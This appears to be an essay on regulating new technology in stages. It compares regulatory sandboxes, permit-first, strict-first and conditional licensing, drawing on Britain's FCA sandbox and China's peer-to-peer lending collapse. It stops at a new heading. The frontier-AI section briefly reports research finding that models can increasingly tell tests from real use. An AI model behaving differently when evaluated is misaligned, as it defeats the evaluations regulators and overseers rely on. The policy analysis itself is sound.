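# Regulatory sandboxes and staged permissiveness in the governance of frontier AI

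## What it means to permit a technology in stages

Staged permissiveness means changing the rules for a new technology in steps, as evidence arrives. A government can start with light rules and tighten them, or start close to a ban and loosen it. Regulators have worked this way with financial products, drones and driverless cars, and have begun to do so with artificial intelligence.

Permitting a technology in stages is a response to a problem of timing. While a technology is young, nobody knows enough about its effects to write good rules for it. By the time the effects are plain, people have built firms and habits around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, called this the dilemma of control in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, in a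 line quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018).

In the 1950s, for example, Arie Haagen-Smit worked out that car exhaust was causing the smog over Los Angeles. Nobody could have written a rule to prevent this smog in 1910, because nobody knew how it formed. By 1955, any such rule had to overcome opposition from carmakers, oil companies and commuters who drove.

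Technology can be controlled, even though a strict reading of the dilemma implies otherwise. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article that reviews some forty years of cases, including smog, finds that control requires both knowledge of a risk and the capacity to act on it, and that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. Engineers could not confidently calculate the odds of a reactor meltdown, but regulators could insist on many layers of precaution because reactors were few, trained staff ran them, and everyone dreaded an accident. Rules on ordinary pollution came late and then caught up. According to the article, catching up is good enough only if the environment does not suddenly collapse or change irreversibly in the meantime.

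The related pacing problem is that technology changes faster than legislatures, agencies and courts do. The 2018 essay treats Collingridge's dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of this problem, but that seems to overlook a difference between them. A parliament that could pass any law in an afternoon would still face the dilemma, since it would not know what to put in the law, while a regulator who knew exactly what to write could still act too late. The two problems often occur together. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act, which the US Congress passed in 1992 to deal with home taping and which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. The essay adds that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect, so an early mistake tends to remain in law.

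The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) restates the problem for AI as an "evidence dilemma": capabilities grow quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits for proof may leave people unprotected.

Collingridge's answer to his own dilemma gets less attention than the dilemma itself. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) explains that he wanted decision-makers to prefer choices they could reverse. For him, a good choice under ignorance is one where people discover a mistake soon, can correct it quickly, and lose little compared with having chosen correctly. He distrusted technologies with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, because those features make mistakes expensive. Staged permissiveness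 roughly institutionalises this advice. Genus and Stirling also point out that Collingridge never said how to work out in advance which people a technology will affect, and staged permissiveness inherits that gap.

### Four regimes and four questions

Governments permit technologies in stages through several legal arrangements, which people often conflate when arguing about AI. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) places permits on a line between exemption, where a firm needs no permission, and prohibition, where it can get none. Near the exemption end, a firm may act by default unless the agency withdraws its approval, while near the prohibition end it must wait until the agency approves.

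The regulatory sandbox comes from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, set out the idea in *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), a report to the Treasury. The report defined a sandbox as a "safe space" in which businesses can test new products and services "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". A sandbox is generally a time-limited test of a product on a restricted scale, under a regulator's supervision and often with some rules relaxed. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* describes tests "in a live market environment", which means that they involve real customers and the firm is liable to them. The FCA can promise not to punish a firm for the test, but that promise does not stop a customer from suing. It also does not bind regulators in other jurisdictions. *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*, the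 Future of Privacy Forum's survey of AI sandboxes, notes that a company with a waiver in Utah remains answerable in California. The survey reports that tests usually last between three months and two years.

Permit-first regulation gives general permission to operate from the start and adds restrictions once harms appear. Its best-known defence is "permissionless innovation", which Winter and Bullock associate with the libertarian writer Adam Thierer. Under this approach, the state enforces existing laws, encourages voluntary standards and otherwise does not intervene. Biber and Ruhl note that an agency can add conditions to a general permit or withdraw it, but cannot bring an activity exempted by statute back under its supervision. Permit-first regulation therefore depends on the agency keeping the power to restrict or withdraw the permission it gives.

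Strict-first regulation starts with a ban or tight limits and relaxes them as evidence of safety accumulates. Some people want this for AI, with a licensing body modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration that would authorise only systems already proven safe. Winter and Bullock object that requiring proof in advance ignores the harm that regulation itself can do, and comparing nuclear power with coal gives their objection some support. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites a projection of about 4,000 early deaths from the lower radiation doses that Chernobyl spread, and an estimate of 13,200 deaths from American coal-fired power in 2010 alone. A country that held back reactors for safety and burned coal instead may well have lost more lives as a result.

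A conditional licence permits a named firm or activity only while the firm meets stated conditions, and the regulator can suspend or withdraw it.

Four questions tell the regimes apart.

| Regime | Who is exposed? | What may firms do if the regulator does nothing? | Who must produce evidence? | How does permission end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandbox | A limited group of test customers | Nothing outside the agreed test | The firm, with the regulator watching | On a fixed date, or sooner if the regulator closes the test |
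| Permit-first | Anyone the product reaches | Anything existing law allows | The regulator, or the people harmed | When the government adds a restriction |
| Strict-first | Almost nobody at first, more people at each relaxation | Only what the initial limits allow | Whoever wants the limits relaxed | When the government restores a limit it had relaxed |
| Conditional licence | Everyone within the licence's scope | Before the grant, nothing; after it, carry on | The firm, to obtain the licence and to keep it | When the regulator suspends or withdraws it |

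The column about doing nothing deserves the most attention, because a regulator that has fallen behind the technology will often do nothing. Under permit-first regulation, inaction lets the product spread, while in a sandbox the firm's temporary permission expires. A licence changes the default on the day it is granted, because a firm that needed the regulator to act before it could start can now continue without further action. If nobody checks the conditions, a conditional licence has the same effect as permit-first regulation but requires more paperwork.

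Some cases fit more than one category. Restricted authorisation, the main tool the FCA proposed for newcomers, is legally a conditional licence, but its small scale and testing purpose also make it a sandbox. It exists because Britain prohibits financial services by default, and a firm that provides them without authorisation commits a criminal offence (Ferguson 2016). Biber and Ruhl describe another mixed case, the notice-of-intent system, in which a firm tells the agency what it plans and goes ahead unless the agency stops it. This system is permit-first by default, but the regulator still knows who is doing what.

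One argument against requiring every firm to supply evidence is that producing it costs money. Biber and Ruhl point out that much of the cost of a permit is fixed, so it burdens small firms most and protects established ones. They would reserve case-by-case permits for activities where the stakes are high and well-chosen conditions can reduce the harm or increase the benefit.

### One product under each regime

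Suppose a London company builds an AI agent, meaning software that carries out a task over many steps without asking its user at each one. This agent reads a customer's bank accounts, moves spare cash to whichever savings account pays most, and settles the bills. Every so often it sends money to the wrong place. (The company and all the figures are invented.)

Limiting the number of customers in a sandbox test limits the possible losses, but it also makes rare errors harder to detect. For example, a company might test an AI payment agent on 500 volunteers for six months, giving it access to £1,000 of each volunteer's money. The agent could lose at most £500,000, and the test would cover 3,000 customer-months. If the agent misdirects a payment for one customer in 1,000 each month, the test should find about three errors, with only a 5% chance of finding none. If the rate is one in 100,000,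 there is a 97% chance that the test finds no errors, even though a launch to two million people would produce about twenty a month.

Safeguards can also limit what a trial tests. For automated investment advice, the FCA suggested that human advisers review each recommendation before any transaction. The same check would protect the volunteers here, but the trial would then not test the agent working alone, which is how the company plans to sell it.

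Permit-first regulation finds rare errors fast. The company launches to everyone, complaints arrive within weeks, and the regulator writes a rule. The evidence is much better than the sandbox's, but it comes from harm to customers. If the rule takes three years to write, the regulator may face the late half of Collingridge's dilemma, because households may by then have arranged their finances around the agent and banks may have closed the services it replaced.

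A government that starts with strict rules might require customers to approve every transfer an AI agent makes, then drop the requirement for transfers between their own accounts, and later for regular bills. Evidence to justify each step is hard to get, because no one can observe how the agent acts alone while the rules prevent it from doing so. Simulation helps somewhat. The FCA's report proposed a "virtual sandbox" in which firms would test on existing data without putting customers at risk. But some effects appear only in use, such as fraudsters learning to write invoices that fool the agent.

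A conditional licence lets the company serve the public provided it limits transfers to £2,000 a day, logs each one, reports errors within a day and holds enough capital to repay losses. If it breaks a condition, the regulator can suspend the licence and stop the next transfer. This kind of licence looks like the best of the four for a product that has already done reasonably well in a test, as long as the regulator has staff who read the logs.

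Under every regime, the typical harm is that people lose money, which someone can pay back. Repayment doesn't undo all the damage (a family that misses its rent may lose its flat), but it undoes enough that a regulator can allow some mistakes and learn from them.

### What is different about frontier AI

The London company almost certainly runs its agent on a model rented from a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them.

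Such a model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. It learns from enormous quantities of text, images and other data, without programmers writing instructions for each task. Whenever it makes an error during this training, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections, which engineers call weights or parameters. Over many adjustments, the network comes to represent patterns in the data. These patterns are not specific to any one job, because the data include bank statements, computer code, chemistry papers and ordinary conversation. The developer then trains the model further to make it more useful, and businesses add their own instructions and connect it to their own tools. They can therefore use the same weights to move savings in one product, write software in another and tutor chemistry students in a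 third.

This undermines the answers in the table. A financial regulator's sandbox tests the savings agent but not the underlying model's other uses. The people exposed include some who will never use the model, such as victims of a cyberattack planned with its help. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts broad, loosely bounded technologies, including AI, among the hardest to control. Their risks depend on how people use them, and a rule for the technology as a whole easily covers too much or too little.

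A system may also change after the regulator permits it. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in capability increasingly come from further training and from extra computing power during use, so a regulator could approve a model in January and find a more capable system running on it by June. They also report that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict behaviour afterwards, and that models can now more often distinguish tests from real use. These findings weaken the evidence from any trial, including a well-run one.

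The last column covers how permission ends. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but not an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Copies of an open-weight model stay wherever people have saved them, and would keep working even if a regulator withdrew the licence. Users can also remove the safeguards.

A model may cause irreversible harm before its developer switches it off. Several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to Bengio and colleagues. A regulator can learn about misdirected savings from complaints and still see the customers repaid. If it learned about a biological attack the same way, it could stop further use of the model, but people would already have died. Permitting a technology, watching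 it and then correcting the rules has a record with reversible harms, but it is an open question whether this approach can work for irreversible harms from frontier AI.

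## Financial sandboxes and what they achieved

In the first year of Britain's sandbox, a company tested a guarantee for people moving house. It promised to sell their old home within 90 days or lend them 95% of the home's market value interest-free. The FCA's 2017 review of that year describes the test without naming the company. The test is a good example of how the sandbox works because every applicant follows much the same route.

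### From application to exit

An applicant must meet five criteria. Its product must belong to financial services, be genuinely new, promise consumers a benefit and be ready to test, and the applicant must need the sandbox's help. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* list signs that an applicant may not need help, such as already having an FCA supervisor who could answer its question, or a product that easily fits the existing rules. A first decision now takes two to three weeks, and a panel of senior staff then takes another eight to twelve, according to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*.

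Once the FCA accepts a company, the two agree on how the test will run, what it will measure and what the company must report. Most start-ups then need restricted authorisation, which lets them do business only up to the volumes in their testing plan. They must still show that they are competent and financially sound, but the FCA scales its requirements to the size of the test.

The FCA has other tools for companies that are unsure of the rules or hindered by them. It can issue individual guidance that explains how it interprets a rule for a particular test, and it won't act against a company that follows that guidance. It can also waive or modify a rule if it is satisfied that compliance would be unduly burdensome or would not serve the rule's purpose, and that doing so would not damage its objectives. This power covers only the FCA's own rules, so Acts of Parliament still apply inside the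 sandbox, as EU law did while Britain was a member.

Companies that expected the FCA's sandbox to exempt them from regulation were often disappointed. For *Regulator reputation and the successful governance of innovation* (2022), a doctoral thesis at Utrecht University, Fahy interviewed 15 companies that had been through the sandbox and six that had not. Existing rules had rarely made their tests illegal, and the sandbox helped mainly by making compliance cheaper while a test was small. Several companies said the sandbox was no faster or easier than ordinary authorisation. Some complained that they had to give customers every document on paper, which ruled out a purely digital product. Fahy found that this requirement came from the habits of established firms, which the FCA seemed unwilling to challenge, and not from any law.

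The FCA agrees on customer safeguards with each company separately. It had considered running tests like clinical trials, using only customers who gave informed consent, but recognised that cautious people might stay away, which would distort the results. The house-moving company had to hold more capital than the regulatory minimum so that it could fund every loan it had promised. Companies that sent money abroad through digital currencies often had to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing.

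Customers also keep most of their usual routes to redress. They can generally complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which need not follow whatever the company agreed with the FCA. If the company fails, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme can compensate them. A waiver weakens this protection somewhat, because the scheme then pays only if the company broke the general law, for example through negligence.

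A test usually lasts about six months. Every company must have a plan for ending its test early with as little harm to customers as possible. At the end of the test, the company sends the FCA a report and, if it wants to carry on, asks the FCA to lift the restrictions on its authorisation. One house-moving company found more demand than it expected during its test, tried several price structures and settled on one that gave customers better value. When Deloitte surveyed participants for *FCA's regulatory sandbox process brings benefits and challenges to participating firms* (2018), they broadly supported the scheme but wanted more clarity about the point of exit.

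### Who gets in

Most applicants to the FCA's sandbox are unsuccessful. The figures below come from the FCA's reply to a freedom of information request, *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026).

| Period | Applications | Acceptances | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cohort (2016) | 69 | 24 | 35% |
| Seventh cohort (2021) | 58 | 13 | 22% |
| All applications to the end of 2022 | 578 | 168 | 29% |
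| April 2023 to March 2024 | 43 | 4 | 9% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

Some decisions in the recent rows may still be pending, since the FCA now takes applications all year. Even so, applications nearly tripled in the latest year, while acceptances hardly changed. The FCA's *Theme 4*, a page of performance figures, attributes the lower acceptance rate to the volume of applications and to companies using other forms of support. More than half of the rejected applications failed on need for support, more than half failed on innovation, and many failed on both. A scheme that admits about fifteen companies a year can be used to study interesting cases, but it could not be the usual way for companies to enter a large industry.

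Acceptance into a sandbox doesn't guarantee that a company will test its product. The FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*, a review of its innovation services, reports that 44% of the accepted companies in wholesale finance ran a test. The figure was only 25% among those that wanted to turn shares in investment funds into digital tokens.

The first-year review was more encouraging. Across the first two cohorts, the FCA counted 146 applications, 50 acceptances and 41 companies that had tested or were testing. (Its later figures show 55 acceptances.) Three-quarters of the first cohort completed their tests, and about 90% of those were heading for a wider launch. Around a third had changed their business model significantly because of what they learned. Some companies never tested, for reasons that included failing to secure a partner. Some companies could not test as planned because banks refused them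 accounts, and would-be insurers often could not meet the initial authorisation requirements even on a small scale.

Two years later, the FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019) reported that companies the regulator supported obtained authorisation about 40% faster than usual. Start-ups in the first cohort had raised £135 million in equity, and about 80% of the companies that had tested successfully were still in business. These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar companies did outside the sandbox. The FCA acknowledged this and planned to collect data for such comparisons.

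### What happened to the companies that got in

A simple comparison of sandbox companies with outsiders would be misleading, because the FCA chooses the entrants and presumably chooses promising ones. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) partly addresses this by comparing entrants with each other. Five cohorts entered between November 2016 and April 2019, so when the first entered, companies that would join the fifth were still outside. If funding rose for the early entrants but not for those still outside, the FCA's selection of promising companies would be an unlikely explanation.

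*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, followed 56 companies quarter by quarter from 2014 to mid-2019 in its main analysis. It measured how companies' fundraising changed when they entered the sandbox, controlling for fixed differences between companies and for shocks that affected all of them in the same quarter. As a check, the economists matched 54 entrants with 158 companies that never entered, using age, industry, location, business status and the sex of the chief executive.

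Under both methods, capital raised increased by about 15%, or roughly $700,000 on an average deal. The probability of raising any money rose by 50%, a figure that the FCA repeats in its ten-year review. This was an increase of about three percentage points, because the average company raised money in only 6% of quarters. Before they joined, early entrants had not been raising more than later entrants, which counts against the idea that companies joined when they were already doing well. The published version also reports significant positive effects on survival and patenting.

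The 15% estimate depends on the unit in which money is measured. Most companies raise nothing in most quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the economists added one to every amount before taking logs. A rise from nothing to $1 million then counts as 13.8 if the data are in dollars and as 0.7 if they are in millions of dollars. Cornelli and colleagues report similar findings from other statistical methods designed to cope with zeros, so an effect probably exists. However, the change in the chance of raising money is easier to trust than the 15%.

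Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, reached a less favourable conclusion about the same five cohorts. They distinguished two reasons sandbox companies could look successful: the FCA might pick better companies (screening), or the experience might improve them (momentum). They matched each entrant with a high-growth start-up founded in the same industry and year, then compared the pairs before and after entry.

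There was some evidence that sandboxes screened for stronger companies, but none that companies did better after entering. Sandbox companies employed about 22 people on average, against 11 in the comparison group, and raised money in 17% of quarters, against 13%. But they were no more likely to raise money after entry than before it, and their assets and staff did not grow significantly.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hellmann and colleagues had only 38 sandbox companies in their main fundraising sample. They estimated that entry lowered the chance of raising money in a quarter by 1.4 percentage points, but the uncertainty they report implies a margin of error of about seven points either way. The three-point rise in the other study is well within that range. Hellmann and colleagues suggest that part of the difference comes from how each team adjusted for a company's age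 and other characteristics. I think entry probably has a modest effect on funding rather than a large one.

Hellmann and colleagues also counted new high-growth companies outside the sandbox in each industry, and found more of them two and three quarters after a company entered the sandbox. Four quarters after an entry, more of the outside companies were raising money. One possible reason is that once the FCA has accepted one company's way of meeting a rule, others can copy it. For example, a crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the FCA to accept the same arrangement.

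This spillover may be the sandbox's largest economic benefit, though the evidence for it is fairly weak. The analysis covered about twenty industries and, for each outcome, checked nine time gaps, only a few of which gave significant results. The FCA may also have admitted companies from industries that were about to grow anyway. If the spillovers are real, some of the first study's comparison companies would also have benefited from the sandbox, which would make the 15% an underestimate.

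### Do these results mean that sandboxes work?

The two studies support the claim that sandboxes help some start-ups raise money. Neither collected data on whether sandboxes make a new technology safer or teach regulators to write better rules. A company can raise capital, survive and file patents while selling something that is bad for its customers. Cornelli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was too early to evaluate the effects on consumers or financial stability.

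Defenders can reply that helping companies raise funding was one of the sandbox's stated aims. The FCA wanted more competition, and new companies cannot compete if investors avoid them because it is unclear how the law will treat them. This is a fair defence of the British scheme as a policy for financial innovation, but it doesn't help a government that wants to use a sandbox to find out whether a product is dangerous.

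Selection is also a problem here. Under an older version of its *Sandbox eligibility criteria*, the FCA counted likely harm to consumers, markets or the financial system against an applicant. This is sensible, but it means that the products most likely to cause harm are the least likely to enter. A clean record inside the sandbox may therefore show that the FCA screens applicants well, but reveal little about whether a six-month test would catch a dangerous product that was admitted.

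Comparing early and late entrants helps to establish what the sandbox did for companies the FCA was willing to admit, but it does not show what would have happened if the FCA had admitted the companies it rejected.

Small tests also hide some dangers. The FCA insisted from the beginning that tests be small, so that none could threaten the financial system. In the case of the house-moving guarantee, suppose 20 customers take part while the housing market is healthy, and 5% of homes fail to sell within 90 days. (These figures are invented, as are the ones that follow.) If the average home is worth £300,000, the company can expect to make one loan of £285,000, which its extra capital easily covers.

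Now suppose the company grows to 20,000 customers and house prices start to fall. If 40% of the homes fail to sell, it must find £2.28 billion for 8,000 loans, probably just as banks become reluctant to lend to it. It might then sell many houses at once to raise cash, pushing prices down further. The danger arises because many customers' sales fail together in a slump, and because the company is now big enough to affect the market. Adding customers to the original test would not have revealed this, because they would all have been selling in the same healthy market. Online lending in China did its worst damage after it had grown to that kind of scale.

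A regulator can partly make up for this by running stress tests, which calculate how a company would fare in a crisis, and by lifting limits in steps instead of all at once. The British scheme allows some of this because the FCA can refuse to lift a restriction when the sandbox test ends. But the evidence for the later steps has to come from outside the sandbox.

### Admission as a seal of approval

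The FCA has tried to stop companies from treating admission to its sandbox as a sign of approval. Its *Regulatory sandbox application guide* warned applicants that the FCA could not endorse their business, and its current guidance discourages applications that seek an endorsement.

Investors seem to treat admission to a sandbox as evidence that a company is good. Cornelli and colleagues, who describe the sandbox as a "stamp of approval", found that companies' funding had already risen significantly in the first quarter after entry, before a typical test had ended and its final report was written. The effect peaked in the third quarter and faded after about two years. It was strongest for small, young companies, which investors know least about, and entrants attracted more first-time and foreign investors.

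They regard this as a benefit, and for investors it may well be one. The FCA has examined the company, a case officer supervises it, and that supervision may improve its governance. Companies whose chief executives had a background in law gained less from entry, which suggests that the regulatory help was itself useful and that publicity did not account for the whole benefit.

I am more concerned about the effect on customers. Before admitting a company, the FCA checked roughly whether it was innovative and likely to obtain a licence, so investors can read admission as a sign of both. But customers may think admission means the product is safe, which the test was supposed to find out. In Deloitte interviews quoted by Hellmann and colleagues, companies said that acceptance made them more credible with customers as well as investors. If that credibility lasts after a disappointing test, it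 could make a bad product easier to sell.

### Harmful products and better rules

There is little direct evidence that the sandbox prevented harm. In its first-year review, the FCA recorded one company that used its exit plan, and that company closed its test because too few customers wanted the product. A third of the first cohort changed their business models, but many tests were about demand and price, so these changes may not have made anything safer.

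The best example of the FCA's idea of human review in practice comes from automated financial advice. In one test, an experienced adviser sat with each customer and could correct the software's recommendation before the customer received it. This could stop bad advice during the test, and the company could use the corrections to improve the algorithm in the product it eventually sold. However, the FCA did not report how many recommendations the advisers changed, so nobody can tell from its review how much harm they prevented.

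Another test came closer to measuring a benefit. A large firm and a technology company offered customers a tool that used their bank transactions to work out how much they could afford to save. Customers who used it saved significantly more over the test period than a control group of similar customers. Few of the FCA's published examples include such a comparison. A comparison of complaints or losses would be much better evidence about safety than the number of companies that reached the market.

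The FCA did not design the sandbox to test better rules. A formal experiment would apply one rule to some companies and a different rule to others, then compare the results. Fahy reviewed everything the FCA had published about the sandbox and found no sign that it intended to do this. The regulator expected to learn informally from individual cases. Companies that hoped to change a rule by showing that it made no sense for their product told her that the effort was futile.

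The FCA did learn informally from the sandbox. While working with the early cohorts, it found that banks were refusing accounts to whole categories of company, especially those using distributed ledgers (shared databases like the one behind Bitcoin). Seventeen companies in the first two cohorts used the technology, and the FCA consulted on guidance for cryptoassets in January 2019. The tests may have informed that guidance, but the timing alone does not prove it. When the company Notabene tested software for sharing information about cryptoasset transfers, the FCA held a roundtable on the results. The software helped other firms comply with an existing requirement, the "travel rule", and the FCA mentions no change to the rule in its account of the test.

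Britain has since opened the Digital Securities Sandbox, which comes closer to testing rules. According to the ScaleUp Institute's *Scaleup programmes*, companies in it issue, trade and settle securities on distributed ledgers under a modified regulatory framework. Regulators can therefore see how different rules work with real transactions, whereas the original sandbox mostly helped companies comply with existing rules.

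Fahy concludes that the original sandbox is best understood as a way of bringing new companies into the supervised market. Many of the people she interviewed had assumed that the FCA would reject anything unfamiliar, and meeting its innovation staff changed their minds. They remained much more suspicious of its other staff, particularly in enforcement. That suspicion matters because a regulator hoping to learn from a test depends on companies being willing to report what went wrong.

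## Late tightening of rules for online lending and internet platforms

A peer-to-peer lending platform is a website that matches savers with borrowers. China's first one opened in 2006, and for nine years the government made no specific rules for the business. By the end of November 2020, no platforms were left in China. The United States and Europe also let search engines, marketplaces and social networks grow before tightening the rules, but they took more than twenty years to do so, and most of the platforms survived.

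### Nine years without rules in China

The Chinese government had decent reasons for leaving online lenders alone. State-owned banks lent mainly to state-owned enterprises and other large borrowers, and savers earned very little on deposits. *Too Much Technology and Too Little Regulation?* (Chen, Deakin and colleagues, 2021) cites a World Bank estimate that small firms' unmet demand for credit equalled 17% of China's GDP. Interest rates on the platforms were around 10% in 2015, compared with around 20% for informal private loans. More than half the borrowers who answered a survey for ACCA's *The rise of peer-to-peer lending* had never borrowed from a traditional lender.

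A local official told Chen and colleagues that even in 2015 the China Banking Regulatory Commission knew little about what the platforms were doing. In July of that year, ten government bodies issued joint guidance, and the central bank explained that the commission would supervise online lending. The guidance warned about fraud and illegal fundraising, but its six stated goals, listed in Borst's *China Sets the Rules for Internet Finance*, were all about developing the industry. By then 419 platforms had run into difficulty that year, 7.5 times as many as in the same period of 2014, according to Beijing Review (2015).

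### How the platforms became banks

On an ordinary peer-to-peer platform, the lender loses money if the borrower doesn't repay, while the platform earns a fee for matching them and carries none of the risk. Chinese platforms began to abandon this model after 2012, and Huang (2022), in *Why did the Peer-to-peer Lending Market Fail in China?*, attributes the change mainly to competition. To attract lenders, platforms promised to repay the principal even if the borrower defaulted. As more platforms entered the market, each had a stronger incentive to make the same promise, and many lenders assumed that a platform could always keep it. By 2016 almost every platform had become a kind of unlicensed bank.

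Suppose a platform takes 100 million yuan from savers, promises them 10% interest, and lends the money for a year at 20%. (These figures are invented, but one executive described a real platform that charged borrowers 30% and paid lenders 10%.) At the end of the year, the platform owes savers 110 million yuan. If 5% of the loans fail completely, it collects 114 million and keeps 4 million. If 12% fail, it collects 105.6 million and is 4.4 million short. It could pay old savers with new savers' money, and nobody would notice the shortfall as long as deposits kept growing.

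Some platforms were frauds from the start. Ezubao, which collapsed in December 2015, had invented many of the projects it advertised. About 900,000 people lost money, and estimates of their total losses range from 38 billion to more than 50 billion yuan. Fraud does not explain all the failures, however. In Huang's records of 6,292 platform failures, the owner ran off in 19% of cases and regulators investigated possible fraud in another 6%. Many of the other platforms ran short of cash or investors, or never made a profit.

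### The rules of 2016

The China Banking Regulatory Commission's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Business Activities of Peer-to-peer Lending* (2016) limited platforms to providing information. Platforms could no longer pool savers' money, guarantee loans or bear the risk of default. A person could borrow at most 200,000 yuan on one platform and 1 million yuan across all of them. Each platform had to register with its local government, but registration was not an endorsement.

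These restrictions would have changed little in 2011, because platforms still mostly introduced borrowers to lenders. By 2016 the same restrictions outlawed the way nearly every platform worked, and Huang's figures show that the market had also become far larger.

| Year | Lent in China | Lent in Britain | New Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $5.5 billion | $0.8 billion | None |
| 2014 | $23.8 billion | $2.1 billion | None |
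| 2015 | $97.6 billion | $3.7 billion | Joint guidance (July) |
| 2016 | $201.3 billion | $4.8 billion | Interim Measures (August) |
| 2017 | $327.8 billion | $6.0 billion | Disclosure guidelines (August) |
| 2018 | $207.6 billion | $6.4 billion | Compliance checklist (August) |

Lending grew by another 63% in the year after the Interim Measures. If the government had acted in 2014, the market would have been one-fourteenth of its 2017 size.

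Platforms that tried to comply found it nearly impossible. A Shenzhen lawyer told Chen and colleagues that registration there seemed to require approval from seven government departments. Platforms also had to keep customers' money at a bank with a subsidiary in the city. This ruled out small banks, which charged 100,000 to 200,000 yuan a year for the service. Big banks had little interest and charged about ten times as much. Yet the rules set no minimum capital, so they did little to keep weak companies out. Chen and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty may even have encouraged borrowers to default, hoping their platform could not sue.

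Between June and August 2018, 243 platforms failed and savers protested in the streets. The government ordered four state-owned companies that specialise in bad loans to step in. An unnamed banking regulator told Asian Legal Business that mass protests were "likely to lead to the cutting-off of the whole industry". Several provinces banned the business, the police moved against individual platforms, and national officials pressed the remaining companies to leave. According to Caixin's *China's 4-Year Crackdown Leaves Just Three P2P Lenders Standing* (2020), the number of platforms had peaked at about 5,000. The last three were gone by 27 November 2020.

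### What savers lost

In August 2020 savers were still owed more than 800 billion yuan (about $115 billion), which was more than half of the 1.49 trillion yuan of loans outstanding in 2018. It was also roughly 13% of everything the platforms lent between 2013 and 2018, but this comparison is less useful because savers often lent the same money again when a loan ended, so the total counts some of it several times. Police had recovered about 80 billion yuan in assets by February 2021.

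If all 50 million investors had shared the unpaid debt equally, each would have been owed about 16,000 yuan, but some people lost far more. Stella Guo, a public relations manager in Shenzhen, put 200,000 yuan into a platform called Tuandai and waited five years before a court told her that she would recover part of it. *Scared by China's P2P scandal, new wave of young investors* quotes her as saying that people had thought of peer-to-peer lending as "something the government encouraged". A government that permits a product by default hasn't examined it, but savers heard official enthusiasm for the industry and took it as an endorsement.

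The closure of the peer-to-peer lending industry left other debts behind. In May 2026 CreditEase, which had opened the first platform, began winding down investment products worth about 50 billion yuan. *Chinese P2P Pioneer CreditEase Begins Clearing Out USD7.4 Billion* cites a former adviser at the company who said the products had grown out of its peer-to-peer business.

Late rules cannot explain all of the losses. Some borrowers would have defaulted under any rules, and the crackdown probably caused some defaults. China also had laws against fraud and unlicensed deposit-taking throughout. According to a Caixin editorial cited by Chen and colleagues, platforms' violations of these laws were common knowledge between 2012 and 2015. The government could therefore have prevented much of the damage by enforcing these laws, without first working out how to regulate a new technology.

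### Britain started earlier

Even before 2014, British lending platforms needed a consumer credit licence from the Office of Fair Trading, which checked that they were fit to hold one but did not supervise them continuously. The FCA took over in April 2014, when the market was still small. It required platforms to obtain authorisation, protect clients' money and hold a small amount of capital. In one of its examples, a platform with £3 billion in loans needs £1.9 million in capital.

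The FCA had committed to reviewing these rules as the market developed. It carried out a review in 2016, consulted in 2018 and introduced stricter rules in 2019, the Treasury minister Rigby (2026) told Parliament in *Lendy*. Under the new rules, people new to peer-to-peer lending could invest no more than 10% of their investable assets in it unless they took regulated advice. According to the FCA, platforms also had to test whether unadvised investors understood the product, and make better plans for closing down in case the platform failed. By then about 275,000 people had more than £5 billion on 68 platforms, according to the FCA estimate in RPC's *FCA announces new rules on peer-to-peer lending* (2019).

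The FCA started early but was still not a good supervisor. Lendy, a platform for property loans, collapsed with more than £160 million outstanding, over £90 million of it in default, according to Financial Reporter's *Regulated P2P firm Lendy enters administration*. FundingSecure failed in October 2019. The FCA later admitted that it had authorised FundingSecure without doing enough to understand that the company had begun lending to property developers. It apologised and offered complainants up to £250 each, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *FCA apologises for failures around FundingSecure authorisation* (2025).

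The FCA also wrote to the heads of platforms about their plans for closing down. Its letter, *Dear CEO*, reports "little evidence" that platforms were monitoring the warning signs that should trigger those plans, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to rely on automatic triggers.

Even so, Lendy's bad loans came to less than 2% of the money in the British market. Zopa, RateSetter and Funding Circle, three of the largest platforms, later stopped offering peer-to-peer loans to ordinary savers, but they were going concerns when they left the market. An index in 4thWay's *Kuflink Restarts, Fails To Complete Largest Loan* shows positive returns for British online lending in all 11 calendar years it covers. The index includes only platforms that supply data, so it probably overstates the industry's returns.

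Early regulation does not fully explain this. Huang points out that Britain had fewer platforms, more professional investors and an established system of credit scores. He also writes that the leading Western platforms never took on liability for defaults. Several British platforms did keep reserve funds to cover bad loans, and a company called Lendy Provision Reserve went into administration with Lendy. But a reserve fund pays out only while it has money, so it is a much weaker commitment than a guarantee. Still, the British rules applied before guarantees could become standard practice.

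### Two liability shields for internet platforms

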